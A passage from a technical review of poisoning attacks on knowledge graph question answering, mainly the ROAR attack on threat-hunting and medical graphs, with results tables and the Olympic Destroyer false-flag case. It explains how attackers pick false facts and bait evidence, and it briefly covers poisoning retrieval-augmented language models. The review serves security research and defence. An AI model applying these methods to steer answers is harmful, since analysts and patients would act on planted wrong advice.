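Earlier attacks on knowledge graphs mostly targeted link predictors, like the one CQD uses. In *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) make a single chosen fact look more or less likely by adding or deleting other facts. The attacker may add facts that link an entity to any other entity in the graph by any relation.

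ROAR restricts the attacker to adding plausible facts. A new fact may use a relation only if the graph already has that relation between entities of the same two categories. (DDoS, launch-by, Brickerbot) passes because other attacks in the graph are linked to the malware that launches them. (DDoS, mitigate-by, BusyBox) would fail unless the graph already listed software products as remedies for attacks. The rule makes false facts harder to spot, but it checks only categories, so ROAR could also select a fact that is true.

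The number of hops also matters. *RAG Safety* (2025) attacks language models that read a knowledge graph. To make a false answer reachable in two hops, it inserts two facts linked by a randomly chosen entity. In the BusyBox case, one fact would be that some malware X targets BusyBox, and the other would give the false remedy for X. If the question also mentions DDoS attacks, exact matching requires a third fact, that X launches them.

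Attacks designed for single links can fail on such questions. Xi and colleagues adapted two of these attacks, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, to threat hunting. On questions about remedies, the MRR of the attacker's chosen answer was 0.04 with no attack. Neither adapted attack raised it, while ROAR's false facts raised it to 0.41. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe ROAR as an attack that degrades link prediction.

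### Attacks on graph classifiers

A graph classifier takes a whole graph as input and labels it. For instance, it might label a program "safe" or "malicious" based on a graph of which functions call one another. In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2020), the attacker inserts a small subgraph into some of the training graphs and changes their labels to a chosen one. The classifier learns to associate the subgraph with that label, so the attacker can later get the same label for a new graph by inserting the subgraph into it. Other attacks don't tamper with training, and *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one that needs only the classifier's outputs.

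These attacks target systems that examine a graph as their input, whereas a threat-hunting system takes the user's question as input and consults the graph to answer it. The 2020 attack also picks nodes at random and rewires the connections between them, without regard to what they mean. A random link between a remedy and a software vendor would look odd in a threat graph.

### Planting passages for text retrieval

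A system that retrieves text can also return an answer chosen by an attacker. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) takes a question and the answer the attacker wants, then creates passages that lead a language model to give that answer. In one variant of the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the planted text changes the answer to the targeted question, but a related question still gets the right answer. A second variant plants a more general false statement to affect related questions too.

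A false fact in a graph can spread further because many questions pass through the same link. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a false statement about the technique used by the malware Stuxnet can spoil the answers to both "how do I mitigate Stuxnet?" and "how do I detect it?" Simply planting an answer works less well when a language model turns the documents into a graph. In their tests on cybersecurity questions, the PoisonedRAG method succeeded 97.4% of the time against ordinary text retrieval and 68.4% against GraphRAG. These passage attacks enter only through the document collection, whereas ROAR can also use the evidence behind the question.

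### Hard cases

Suppose a researcher mistakenly reports that a new password repairs devices hit by Brickerbot. The graph then contains a false fact that an attacker might have planted, and analysts get the same bad advice. This isn't an attack, because NIST's definition requires "deliberate interference". If Brickerbot's author finds the report and spreads it so that more graphs will include it, that is fact poisoning, even though someone else made the mistake. A filter that checks only the fact can't distinguish the two cases, and for the analyst's purposes it should remove the fact in both.

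A vendor that exaggerates is harder to classify, because the answer depends on its intent. A firm might knowingly make the false claim that its product stops every kind of malware on small devices. If it publishes the claim so that threat-hunting systems will recommend the product, this is a chosen-answer attack, with the product as a*. The attacker doesn't have to be a malware author. If the firm only wants to impress customers and the claim happens to end up in a graph, the firm is just as dishonest, but it hasn't deliberately interfered with the system.

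Such a claim can also gain authority as others repeat it. ICS-CERT's *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017), a US government alert, relies heavily on Radware's report and repeats its precautions. Nothing suggests that Radware exaggerated, and the alert credits the firm. But a graph that omits the credit might show the same advice as coming from two independent sources.

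The hardest case to classify is malware that really does what it appears to do. If Brickerbot launches real DDoS attacks, the analyst's observations and query are both correct. The traffic is still bait evidence if the malware's author added the attacks to mislead analysts. If the author only wanted to launch DDoS attacks, the analyst sees the same traffic, asks the same question and may get the same wrong remedy, but the cause is an outdated graph.

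The remedy for an outdated graph would help in both situations. Once someone adds (DDoS, launch-by, Brickerbot), Brickerbot meets all three of the analyst's conditions, so the extra behaviour no longer counts against it. Xi and colleagues use this triple as an example of a plausible poisoning fact. Whether it is poison or a correction depends on whether Brickerbot has started launching DDoS attacks.

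## Adding false facts to the graph

Researchers first tested fact poisoning on link predictors, which answer one-hop questions such as "which malware targets BusyBox?" A few added facts were enough to change some of the answers. ROAR has to change the answers to questions with several hops and conditions, so it selects its false facts differently.

### Poisoning single-link prediction

A link predictor learns its embeddings from the stored facts, so a false fact can move the entities it mentions the next time the model trains. TransE, one of the simplest predictors, adds a relation's vector to the first entity's position and scores the fact highly if the result lies near the second entity. An attacker can lower the score of a true but missing fact by adding a false fact that moves one of the true fact's entities, so that the result lies farther from the second entity.

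Zhang and colleagues do this in two steps. They first calculate the direction in which a small shift of the entity lowers the target fact's score fastest. They then rate each possible false fact about that entity by comparing its score after the shift with its score before:

benefit = λ₂ · f(shifted entity, r, other entity) − λ₃ · f(entity, r, other entity)

Here f is the predictor's own score, and λ₂ and λ₃ are weights. The attacker adds the facts with the highest benefit. Training then pulls the entity towards a position that fits the false facts but not the target.

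One experiment targeted 100 facts from WN18, a benchmark drawn from the WordNet dictionary. Adding six false facts per target cut TransE's HIT@10, the share of right answers ranked in the top ten, from 0.70 to 0.53, while six random facts per target cut it only to 0.68. Deleting one well-chosen fact per target was far more damaging, lowering HIT@10 to 0.26. On FB15k, where each entity has more facts constraining its embedding, eight additions per target lowered the score only from 0.49 to 0.42. An indirect version of the attack adds facts about a neighbour of the entity instead, so that anyone who checks the entity's own facts finds nothing wrong. It had little effect even with many more facts, as 20 additions per target on WN18 reduced HIT@10 only to 0.67.

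An attacker can also lower a fact's rank by raising a competing fact. *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that does this. In its fraud-detection example, a model predicts that Karl is affiliated with Joe the mobster. The attacker picks a decoy, Bob, who is not under suspicion, and tries to make the model link Karl to Bob instead. The attacker adds only facts from which the model will infer that link, not the link itself.

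The most effective pattern was symmetry. In the fraud example, adding (Bob, affiliated-with, Karl) would also raise the score of (Karl, affiliated-with, Bob). The predictor DistMult always gives these two facts the same score, because it multiplies the vectors of the two entities and the relation coordinate by coordinate and sums the products, so the order of the entities doesn't matter. On WN18RR, a version of WN18 without its inverse relations, the symmetry attack cut DistMult's MRR on the target facts from 0.90 to 0.57, while the method of Zhang and colleagues cut it to 0.82. The attack added up to two facts for each of 1,315 targets, in total about 3% of the training graph.

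Exploiting symmetry would work poorly against a threat graph. Reversing (BusyBox, target-by, Mirai) gives (Mirai, target-by, BusyBox), in which software attacks malware. ROAR's plausibility rule would reject that fact because the relation never links those two categories in that order.

In a second paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) looked for the stored fact that had most influenced a prediction. They estimated this influence without retraining the model, for example by comparing the embeddings of the stored fact and the predicted one. The model ranked all 100 target facts first, so MRR started at 1.00. Deleting the most influential neighbouring fact for each target reduced DistMult's MRR on WN18RR to 0.25.

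An attacker who can only add facts did much worse. The method takes the influential fact, replaces one of its entities with the most dissimilar one in the graph, and adds the result. This lowered MRR on WN18RR by 11% to 14% for three of the four predictors, and for TransE it was no better than adding random facts nearby. On FB15k-237, the best additions lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.61, but random facts from anywhere in the graph lowered it to 0.66. Retraining alone probably caused most of that fall, since a model that happens to rank a fact first will not always do so when retrained.

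These attackers want to change specific predictions. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, instead consider an attacker who knows neither the test facts nor the model and aims to make predictions worse in general. They extract rules from the graph, such as "someone born in a city was born in the country where the city lies". They then corrupt the less reliable rules by swapping one relation, which can produce "someone who studied in a city was born in the country where the city lies". Finally, they add the conclusions of the corrupted rules to the graph as false facts.

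When the attack added facts equal to 10% of those stored, the HIT@10 of NCRL, a predictor that learns such rules, fell by 28% on WN18RR, from 0.61 to 0.44. Random additions reduced it to 0.53. The test favoured the attack because NCRL had also supplied the rules to corrupt. When the rules came from another tool, the score fell only to 0.48. The score of R-GCN, a neural network that combines information from each entity's neighbours, did not fall. *LLMAtKGE* (2025) uses large language models to carry out attacks.

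### How ROAR chooses its false facts

Xi and colleagues start from the queries. The attacker trains a query-answering system on a surrogate graph, samples some queries that contain the trigger and some that don't, and calculates where the trigger's anchors would have to lie for the first group to reach the chosen answer. The optimisation minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = average of Δ(query, chosen answer) over queries with the trigger + λ · average of Δ(query, right answer) over other queries

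Δ is the distance between two embeddings. The first part pulls the affected queries towards the chosen answer, and the second keeps the other queries near their correct answers. The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about side effects. For a wrong-answer attack, the first part instead pushes the affected queries away from their correct answers.

The optimisation can change only the embeddings of the trigger's anchors and their neighbours. It keeps everything else fixed, on the assumption that a few added facts will hardly affect distant entities in a large graph.

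The attacker optimises positions first because searching directly for the best set of facts would take too long. In the threat graph, 178,000 entities and 23 relations give about four million possible facts that start from a single anchor, before the plausibility rule removes any. Testing each set properly would mean retraining the system. Positions can change by small amounts, so ordinary gradient methods can improve them step by step.

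ROAR then looks for facts that would produce roughly those positions:

1. Take each entity that the optimisation was allowed to move.
2. List the facts that would link it to an entity outside that group, and discard any that break the plausibility rule.
3. Follow each fact's relation from the optimised position and measure how close the result comes to the other entity.
4. Add the facts that come closest, up to the budget.

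These facts would fit well if the anchors were already where the attacker wants them, so training on the facts pulls the anchors toward those positions. The 2024 survey *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* describes ROAR's goal as making a targeted fact more likely to be true. That description fits the earlier attacks better, because ROAR's loss contains no target fact and the added facts don't have to mention the chosen answer.

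### An example on the small map

The invented map of BusyBox and its malware shows how the two parts of the loss conflict. BusyBox is at (0, 0), DDoS at (0, 4), Mirai at (4, 2), Brickerbot at (4, 0), and a botnet that doesn't target BusyBox at (4, 4). Distance is again the horizontal difference plus the vertical difference. With points, the question about malware that targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks ends at (7, 2), close to credential reset at (7.5, 2). Suppose the attacker wants the answer to be the vendor patch, at (7, 5).

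The query has to end three units higher. BusyBox supplies only one of the two conditions, and intersection takes their mean, so BusyBox must rise by six, to (0, 6). The first part of the loss is then zero for this query. But the question "which malware targets BusyBox?", which doesn't contain the trigger, now leads to (4, 7). The malware closest to that point is the other botnet, which is the wrong answer, so the second part of the loss grows. The best compromise puts BusyBox somewhere below (0, 6), depending on λ.

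Whichever trade-off the attacker chooses, the search for facts to add will favour malware high on the map. The obvious candidate is the false fact (BusyBox, target-by, other botnet), which passes the plausibility rule.

One such fact isn't enough to change the top answer. Suppose training places BusyBox at the average of the positions that fit each of its facts exactly. Those positions are (0, 1) and (0, −1) for the facts about Mirai and Brickerbot, and (0, 3) for the false fact. The average is (0, 1), so the query ends at (7, 2.5) and credential reset still ranks first. With 11 false facts about botnets at (4, 4), BusyBox moves to about (0, 2.54) and the query ends at about (7, 3.27). The vendor patch then ranks narrowly first, at a distance of 1.73, compared with 0.5 + 1.27 = 1.77 for credential reset. An anchor with hundreds of true facts would be much harder to move.

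Xi and colleagues adapted two attacks for comparison with ROAR, one from Zhang and colleagues and one from the first paper by Bhardwaj and colleagues. Both pull the anchor and the chosen answer together but ignore the relations and other conditions between them in a query. If BusyBox sat exactly on the vendor patch, at (7, 5), following target-by and mitigate-by would move the query to (10.5, 4.5), a distance of 3.5 + 0.5 = 4 from the patch. No other remedy on this map is closer to that point, but in a graph with thousands of remedies, many would be. ROAR accounts for the extra distance because its loss includes the whole calculation.

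Judging by the map, each additional condition should also weaken the attack, because it reduces the anchor's share in the mean. Xi, Pang and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, an earlier version of the ROAR paper. Before the attack, the chosen flaw had an MRR of zero. For questions made up of one-hop conditions, false facts raised it to 0.51 with three conditions, 0.37 with five and 0.23 with seven. An analyst who describes more of what they found is therefore harder to mislead this way. The attack did better when the longest condition took two hops (0.78, 0.63 and 0.38), probably because errors build up over several hops and leave the longer conditions with less influence than the short trigger.

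### The experiments

Xi and colleagues built their threat graph from CVE reports, the National Vulnerability Database and ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. The attacker may add 100 false facts, about 0.01% of the graph's 996,000 facts. The 2024 attack by Zhao and colleagues, which tries to damage every prediction, used a share about a thousand times larger.

The same budget applied to a medical graph and to two general graphs, drawn from Freebase and WordNet. For the general graphs, the system used KG2E, which represents each entity as a Gaussian distribution, a spread of likely positions around a centre.

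| Graph | Entities | Facts | Share of false facts | Method | Trigger's anchor | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat hunting | 178,000 | 996,000 | 0.01% | Query2Box | Google Chrome | "Bypass a restriction" (flaw); "download new Chrome release" (remedy) |
| Medical | 85,000 | 5,646,000 | 0.002% | GQE | Sore throat | Cold (diagnosis); throat lozenges (treatment) |
| Freebase | 15,000 | 620,000 | 0.02% | KG2E | Doctor of Medicine | *The Communist Manifesto* |
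| WordNet | 41,000 | 93,000 | 0.11% | KG2E | United Kingdom | United States |

The attacker's surrogate graph shared 70% of the facts in the threat graph and half of the facts in the other graphs. Each test used about 1,800 queries with the trigger and as many without it. Xi and colleagues had the attacker choose answers that the untouched system ranked low, so a high rank after the attack is good evidence that the false facts caused it.

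Advice to update Chrome poses little danger, so the threat-hunting test measures the attacker's control over the answer more than the harm it would do. The 2021 version used a more worrying example, in which questions about Android returned one of the less severe Android flaws. An analyst who believed that answer might treat a serious break-in as a minor one. The false facts raised the flaw's MRR from 0 to 0.53 and its remedy's MRR from 0 to 0.29. These results are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because the 2021 system was much less accurate, with an MRR of 0.61 on ordinary questions about flaws, compared with 0.98 for the later system.

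### How well the false facts worked

In the 2023 tests, adding 100 false facts raised the chosen flaw's HIT@5 from 0.05 to 0.55. The table gives HIT@5 for all six kinds of question and includes only the better of the two adapted attacks, which was the same one throughout. The columns for the chosen answer come from chosen-answer attacks, which aim to raise the score, and the columns for the right answer come from separate wrong-answer attacks, which aim to lower it.

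| Questions about | Chosen answer, no attack | Chosen answer, adapted attack | Chosen answer, ROAR | Right answer, no attack | Right answer, adapted attack | Right answer, ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Remedies | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Treatments | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
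| Freebase | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| WordNet | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

ROAR beat the adapted attacks in every row. This supports optimising over whole queries, but it is weaker evidence of how good the earlier attacks are at their own task. Both were designed to change the score of a single fact, and Xi and colleagues had to give them a new objective.

The attacker's chosen answer did not always rank first when it reached the top five. After the attack, the chosen flaw had an MRR of 0.39. Each question that ranks the flaw first adds a score of 1 to that average, so the flaw ranked first in at most 39% of questions. The same calculation gives upper limits of 41% for remedies and 59% for treatments. An analyst who follows only the first suggestion would therefore be misled less often than the HIT@5 figures imply, but one who tries all five would meet the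 attacker's answer in more than half of cases.

Wrong-answer attacks were less effective. They cut the right remedy's MRR from 0.72 to 0.29, but it stayed in the top five for 61% of the affected questions. The gap between promoting a chosen answer and displacing the right one was largest for treatments. The false facts promoted throat lozenges very effectively but removed few of the right treatments from the top five. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the many diagnoses linked to each treatment in the medical graph. Such a treatment may be easy to connect to one more symptom but hard to separate from its existing diagnoses.

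In the studies of single links, sparse graphs were easier to poison because each entity had few true facts constraining its embedding. ROAR's results don't follow this pattern. WordNet has about two facts per entity and Freebase about 41, and the 100 false facts were a larger share of the WordNet graph, yet the chosen answer reached the top five less often there. Both graphs used KG2E, so the embedding method doesn't explain the difference. The relations and triggers differ, but with only one trigger per graph, it is impossible to tell how much they matter.

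Xi and colleagues also simulated questions about new flaws that the graph doesn't yet contain, by removing a quarter of the flaws from the threat graph and asking for their remedies. The system can still answer by analogy, since similar flaws often have similar remedies. The false facts raised the HIT@5 of the attacker's chosen remedy from 0.01 to 0.51, while the adapted attacks had no effect.

### Side effects on other questions

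The introduction to the ROAR paper describes an attack on the medical system that succeeds over 97% of the time "without any impact" on non-target questions. That rate comes from combining false facts with planted evidence; false facts alone reached 86%. The claim of no impact is also too strong, because in the paper's own results the combined attack lowered HIT@5 on other treatment questions by 0.01, and several attacks on other systems did more damage.

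False facts alone lowered MRR by at most 0.05, for WordNet in the chosen-answer attack and for remedies in the wrong-answer attack. The largest drop in HIT@5 was 0.04. Questions about diagnoses showed no measurable change. The adapted attacks, which have no term to protect other queries, lowered MRR by up to 0.12 and HIT@5 by up to 0.11.

For remedies, a drop of 0.05 would take MRR from 0.95 to about 0.90. Someone who retests the system on a fixed set of questions after each update might notice. They would still have to work out whether the cause was an attack, an ordinary mistake in the new data or the retraining itself, and the average would not show that the worst errors all concern Chrome. An attacker could also increase λ to reduce the side effects, though this would probably weaken the main effect.

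### When more false facts do less

Adding more false facts does not always make an attack more effective. In the single-link attack by Zhang and colleagues, each extra addition helped, but less than the one before, because the attacker had used the best ones first. In Xi and colleagues' tests of ROAR's combined attack, however, chosen-answer attacks were less successful with 200 false facts than with smaller numbers.

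The way ROAR selects facts explains this. It rates each candidate separately and takes the best ones, without checking how they work together. By definition, facts 101 to 200 fit the attacker's target positions less well than the first 100. If one fact suits BusyBox at (0, 3) and another suits it at (2, −1), training on both leaves BusyBox somewhere between the two and undoes part of the attack's effect. The ratings are also only estimates, since they assume that most of the graph stays fixed, and adding many facts makes that assumption less accurate.

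Removing some false facts from a poisoned graph might therefore do little to weaken the attack, and could even strengthen it if the attacker had added too many. An attacker can avoid adding too many by testing different numbers of false facts on the surrogate graph before releasing any.

### What the tests leave open

Xi and colleagues attacked GQE, Query2Box and KG2E, which were already several years old in 2023. All three turn a query into a point, box or distribution in the embedding space. Nobody seems to have published a test of ROAR's false facts against CQD, QTO, GNN-QE or UltraQuery. *Logic Diffusion for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023) tested GQE and other methods on a noisy graph, but it made the noise by mixing in facts from another benchmark, up to half of the data, rather than by adding 100 facts chosen to mislead.

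Most later attacks target systems with language models. In *BadSKP* (2026), the attacker poisons the graph that a language model uses so that questions about one entity produce refusals or irrelevant answers. *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (2026) examines question answering with graph neural networks, but its attacks change the question rather than the graph.

Newer query-answering methods will probably respond differently. CQD combines the scores of single links, so the older attacks on link predictors may threaten it more directly than they threaten Query2Box. The variant of CQD that Gregucci and colleagues tested gives every stored link the maximum score, and this would include any false link an attacker added. The attacker would not need to move any embeddings to attack that variant or a system that uses exact matching.

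*RAG Safety* uses such a shortcut against language models that read a graph. It follows the graph's true links to the last entity before the answer, then attaches the false answer there with the relation the question asks about. For the BusyBox question, the single fact (Mirai, mitigate-by, vendor patch) would be enough. SPARQL would immediately return the vendor patch alongside the credential reset. Query2Box might barely change its ranking after training on the same fact, because one fact among many has little effect on the positions. Learned answering may thus resist a single false fact better than exact matching does, though ROAR shows that a hundred well-chosen ones can defeat it.

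The experiments also put the false facts straight into the graph. A real attacker may have to publish reports instead, and would then depend on the victim collecting them, the extraction software extracting the intended facts, and the system retraining before anyone removes those facts. If some of the 100 facts are missing when the system retrains, the rest may no longer move the anchor in the planned direction, because ROAR selected them for a graph that contained all 100.

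## Misleading the question with planted evidence

ROAR's second variant uses bait evidence to change the question without changing the graph. The attacker makes the malware show an extra behaviour, the analyst adds it to the query, and the system returns a different answer. False facts, by contrast, work only after they have entered the graph and the system has retrained on them.

### How ROAR chooses the bait

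In an example from Xi and colleagues, an analyst asks how to mitigate the malware that targets BusyBox and launches permanent denial-of-service (PDoS) attacks, which disable devices for good. The malware is Brickerbot, and the right answer is hardware replacement. The attacker wants the system to recommend a credential reset instead.

As with false facts, the attacker first calculates a useful position and then looks for something real that lies near it. Let q be the embedding of the original question, q⁺ the embedding of the planted conditions and a* the embedding of the chosen answer. The attacker searches for the q⁺ that minimises

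loss(q⁺) = Δ(I(q, q⁺), a*)

Here I is the intersection operator and Δ is distance, as before. For a wrong-answer attack, the attacker pushes the combined query away from the right answer instead:

loss(q⁺) = −Δ(I(q, q⁺), right answer)

Neither loss has a term that protects other questions, because nobody else's question changes.

The attacker then needs a behaviour that malware could actually show. ROAR searches for one outward from the chosen answer, using the surrogate graph:

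1. Start at credential reset.
2. Step back along mitigate-by to the malware that a credential reset fixes. Treat each step as a small query of its own and keep the one whose embedding lies closest to q⁺. In the example this leads to Miori, another piece of malware.
3. Step back again, along launch-by, to the attacks that Miori launches, and keep the closest. This gives RCE (remote code execution), in which an intruder runs commands on a device from a distance.
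4. Stop when no suitable neighbours remain. Replace Miori with a variable and attach the result to the question.

The analyst now asks about malware that targets BusyBox and launches both PDoS and RCE attacks. At each step, the search considers only categories already in the question, so the bait resembles the evidence the analyst was already entering. In the experiments, ROAR could attach up to two such chains to each question.

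The surrogate graph already contains every link in the chain. According to the graph, Miori launches RCE attacks and a credential reset fixes Miori. An analyst who looked up the evidence for the recommendation would find a chain of genuine facts about the wrong malware.

### Why the bait has to overshoot

The small map from the earlier sections shows what minimizing the loss is meant to achieve. We add PDoS at (0, 1) and RCE at (0, 4.5). With points, BusyBox leads to (4, 1) and PDoS to (4, 0), so the original question passes through (4, 0.5) and ends at (7, 0.5). Hardware replacement, at (7, 0), is 0.5 away, and credential reset, at (7.5, 2), is 2 away.

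If intersection is the plain mean, the bait has to lie as far beyond credential reset as the original question lies short of it, at (8, 3.5), because bait placed on credential reset itself would move the mean only halfway there. The RCE condition leads to (7, 3.5), which is close enough. The mean of (7, 0.5) and (7, 3.5) is (7, 2), which is 0.5 from credential reset and 2 from hardware replacement, so the two remedies swap places in the ranking.

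This calculation slightly overstates the attack's effect. The loss combines the original question and the bait at the remedy, so strictly it describes a remedy that works against Brickerbot and also against some malware that launches RCE attacks. The analyst's question is about a single piece of malware that meets all three conditions. Combining the conditions at the malware instead gives (4, 1.5), and the query ends at (7, 1.5). Credential reset still ranks first, but its lead is smaller, with a distance of 1 compared with 1.5 for the runner-up.

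### A reasoning failure or a misleading question?

As in the earlier example of added DDoS attacks, no malware in the graph meets all three conditions. SPARQL would therefore return nothing, while a learned system returns the closest matches. The correct real-world answer is still hardware replacement.

In a chosen-answer attack, the system reasons incorrectly. Adding a condition with "and" can only remove answers, so credential reset, which doesn't answer the original question, can't answer the longer one. The system ranks it first only because it treats "and" as something close to an average.

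The results of wrong-answer attacks are harder to interpret because Xi and colleagues still count the original question's answers as correct after the bait has been added. If those answers don't meet the planted condition in the graph, a system that applied every condition strictly would drop them too. An exact engine could return nothing and score zero. Some of the measured damage therefore comes from following the altered question correctly, and the published scores don't separate this from bad inference.

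Planted evidence can lead to a misleading answer even when the engine makes no mistakes. Suppose the graph lists a second malware that targets BusyBox and launches both PDoS and RCE attacks, and that a firmware update fixes it. The original question returns both hardware replacement and the update. Adding the RCE condition removes hardware replacement and leaves only the update. That answer is correct for the new question, but the new question no longer matches the graph's entry for Brickerbot. Better reasoning wouldn't fix this. Someone would have to update that entry, or the analyst would have to ask the question again without the RCE condition.

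### How well planted evidence worked

Xi and colleagues tested planted evidence on the same graphs, triggers and chosen answers they had used to test false facts. They also tested a combined attack that alternates between the two methods. It selects false facts, retrains the attacker's own copy of the system on them, chooses evidence to plant that suits the retrained copy, and repeats until the results settle.

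All scores in the table are HIT@5 except those in the fourth column. Before the attacks, the chosen answers had a HIT@5 of at most 0.10.

| Questions about | Chosen answer, planted evidence | Chosen answer, combined | Chosen answer, combined (MRR) | Right answer, no attack | Right answer, planted evidence | Right answer, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
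| Remedies | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Diagnoses | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Treatments | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Freebase | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| WordNet | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Planted evidence did more damage than false facts in every row, and the gap was widest in wrong-answer attacks on the threat graph. There, the right flaw stayed in the top five for 72% of the affected questions under false facts, but only 22% under planted evidence. Xi and colleagues explain that false facts are fixed in advance for all questions with the trigger, whereas ROAR tailors the planted evidence to each question, an advantage that a real malware author might not have.

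The paper's headline success rate of 0.97 is the HIT@5 for throat lozenges in the combined attack on treatment questions. HIT@5 counts any appearance in the top five, and lozenges often weren't first. Given their MRR of 0.71, they ranked first for between 44% and 65% of questions. For remedies, HIT@5 and MRR were both 0.72, so the attacker's remedy was nearly always first when it reached the top five, and it ranked first for 63% to 72% of questions. An analyst who acts on the top suggestion would therefore be in at least as much danger from the attack with the lower HIT@5.

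Wrong-answer attacks show a similar contrast. The combined attack cut the HIT@5 of the right flaw from 0.98 to 0.06, but that of the right treatment only from 0.78 to 0.45. Xi and colleagues attribute such differences to the shape of the graphs. Because each treatment links to many diagnoses, a query that the bait pushes towards a different diagnosis may still end near the same treatment. The HIT@5 of diagnoses, which lack this protection, fell to 0.01.

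In all these tests, Xi and colleagues added the planted conditions directly to the queries. They didn't alter any malware or watch an analyst investigate it. They acknowledge that a real attacker would have to turn the conditions into a program that still works. An analyst might also overlook the new behaviour, or decide it's irrelevant and leave it out.

### Conditions, triggers and budgets

The combined attack was less effective on questions with more conditions. The 2021 version of the paper had found the same for false facts. On the small map, if the analyst records one more genuine symptom, which leads to Brickerbot's position at (4, 0), the mean of the four conditions becomes (4, 1.125) and the query ends at (7, 1.125). Hardware replacement is then 1.125 away and credential reset 1.375, so hardware replacement, the right remedy, ranks first again even with the bait still in the question.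 Adding observations is therefore a reasonable precaution, as long as most of them are not bait.

Longer chains elsewhere in the question made the attack stronger, as they did with false facts. Xi and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate over the hops.

Planted evidence and false facts both generally did worse when the trigger was longer. The default trigger starts from Google Chrome, which is one hop from the flaw and two from the remedy. Xi and colleagues also tried starting from an attack pattern, two and three hops away respectively, and from an attack technique, three and four hops away. False facts start near the trigger's anchor and planted evidence starts from the chosen answer, so both have less influence as the distance between anchor and answer grows.

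The combined attack coped better with long triggers than false facts alone did. With the most distant anchor, the chosen answer reached an MRR of at least 0.30 and a HIT@5 of at least 0.44. In wrong-answer attacks on remedies, though, the combined attack did slightly worse than planted evidence alone for both longer triggers. Each half of the combined attack adapts to the other, so ineffective false facts can lead the search to worse planted evidence.

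This attack can work with little planted evidence. In one set of tests, a single planted condition raised the HIT@5 of the attacker's chosen answer by 0.44 without any false facts. The combined attack came close to its best results with 50 to 100 false facts and one or two planted conditions. A malware author could plant those conditions by adding one or two behaviours to the program, without redesigning it.

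Planted evidence also worked on questions about flaws missing from the graph. With a quarter of the flaws removed, it raised the HIT@5 of the attacker's chosen remedy from 0.01 to 0.65 and cut that of the right remedy from 0.78 to 0.11. In the medical graph, with a quarter of the diagnoses removed, the HIT@5 of the attacker's chosen treatment rose from 0.08 to 0.78, while that of the right treatment fell only from 0.70 to 0.51. The system answers questions about missing flaws by analogy with similar known ones. Xi and colleagues suggest that this similarity also lets the attack succeed, since the planted evidence only has to make the unknown flaw look like a different family of known flaws.

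### Staged evidence in a real investigation

Malware authors have planted evidence to mislead investigators before. On 9 February 2018, the Olympic Destroyer malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It shut down display screens and Wi-Fi and took the Games' website offline, so visitors couldn't print their tickets. Security firms soon began linking it to known groups. According to CyberScoop's *Winter Olympics hack shows how advanced groups can fake attribution*, most of the early attributions relied largely on a few samples of the malware.

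Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, examined the conflicting clues in those samples. The malware checked for a file whose name resembled file names used in a bank theft by Lazarus, a group that researchers widely link to North Korea, and it wiped large files in the same unusual way as a Lazarus tool. It also shared 18.5% of its code with a tool of APT3, a Chinese group, but that tool was based on Mimikatz, a password stealer that anyone can download. The malware loaded four data structures from a published exploit but never used them. Talos thought they were probably a trap for analysts but might have been left over from an abandoned feature.

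The most convincing clue was the Rich header, a part of the file in which Microsoft's software records the tools that built a program. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on the security firm Kaspersky's Securelist site, says the firm's similarity search found a "100% match" with Lazarus components and no overlap with any other known file. Some of the firm's researchers were sceptical because the attack didn't fit Lazarus's motives or habits, so they checked the header by hand. A companion Securelist article explains that the header listed tools from Visual Studio 6, but the program contained startup code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The attackers had copied the header from a Lazarus file. They forgot to do so in a later sample, which they apparently built in a hurry.

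The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) attributes the attack to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and says its hackers tried to pass as North Korean and Chinese. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announces charges accusing two of the officers of developing parts of the malware.

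Kaspersky's similarity search is the part of the case most like ROAR. The attackers controlled the evidence, an automated system compared it with known malware, and the system returned the false culprit they had planted. But the investigators were asking who was responsible, not how to repair the damage, and they weren't using the kind of learned reasoning over a knowledge graph that ROAR targets. Because the clues pointed to several groups, the overall result was also closer to a wrong-answer attack than to a chosen-answer one.

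The forged header goes beyond what ROAR's attacker may do, because it replaced genuine evidence instead of adding to it. The unused exploit structures fit those limits better. The forgery was also easier to expose than ROAR's bait would be, because it misstated how the program had been built and the program's code contradicted it. If Brickerbot's author makes the malware launch real RCE attacks, an equally careful examination would only confirm that it does.

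### Rewording a question without changing its meaning

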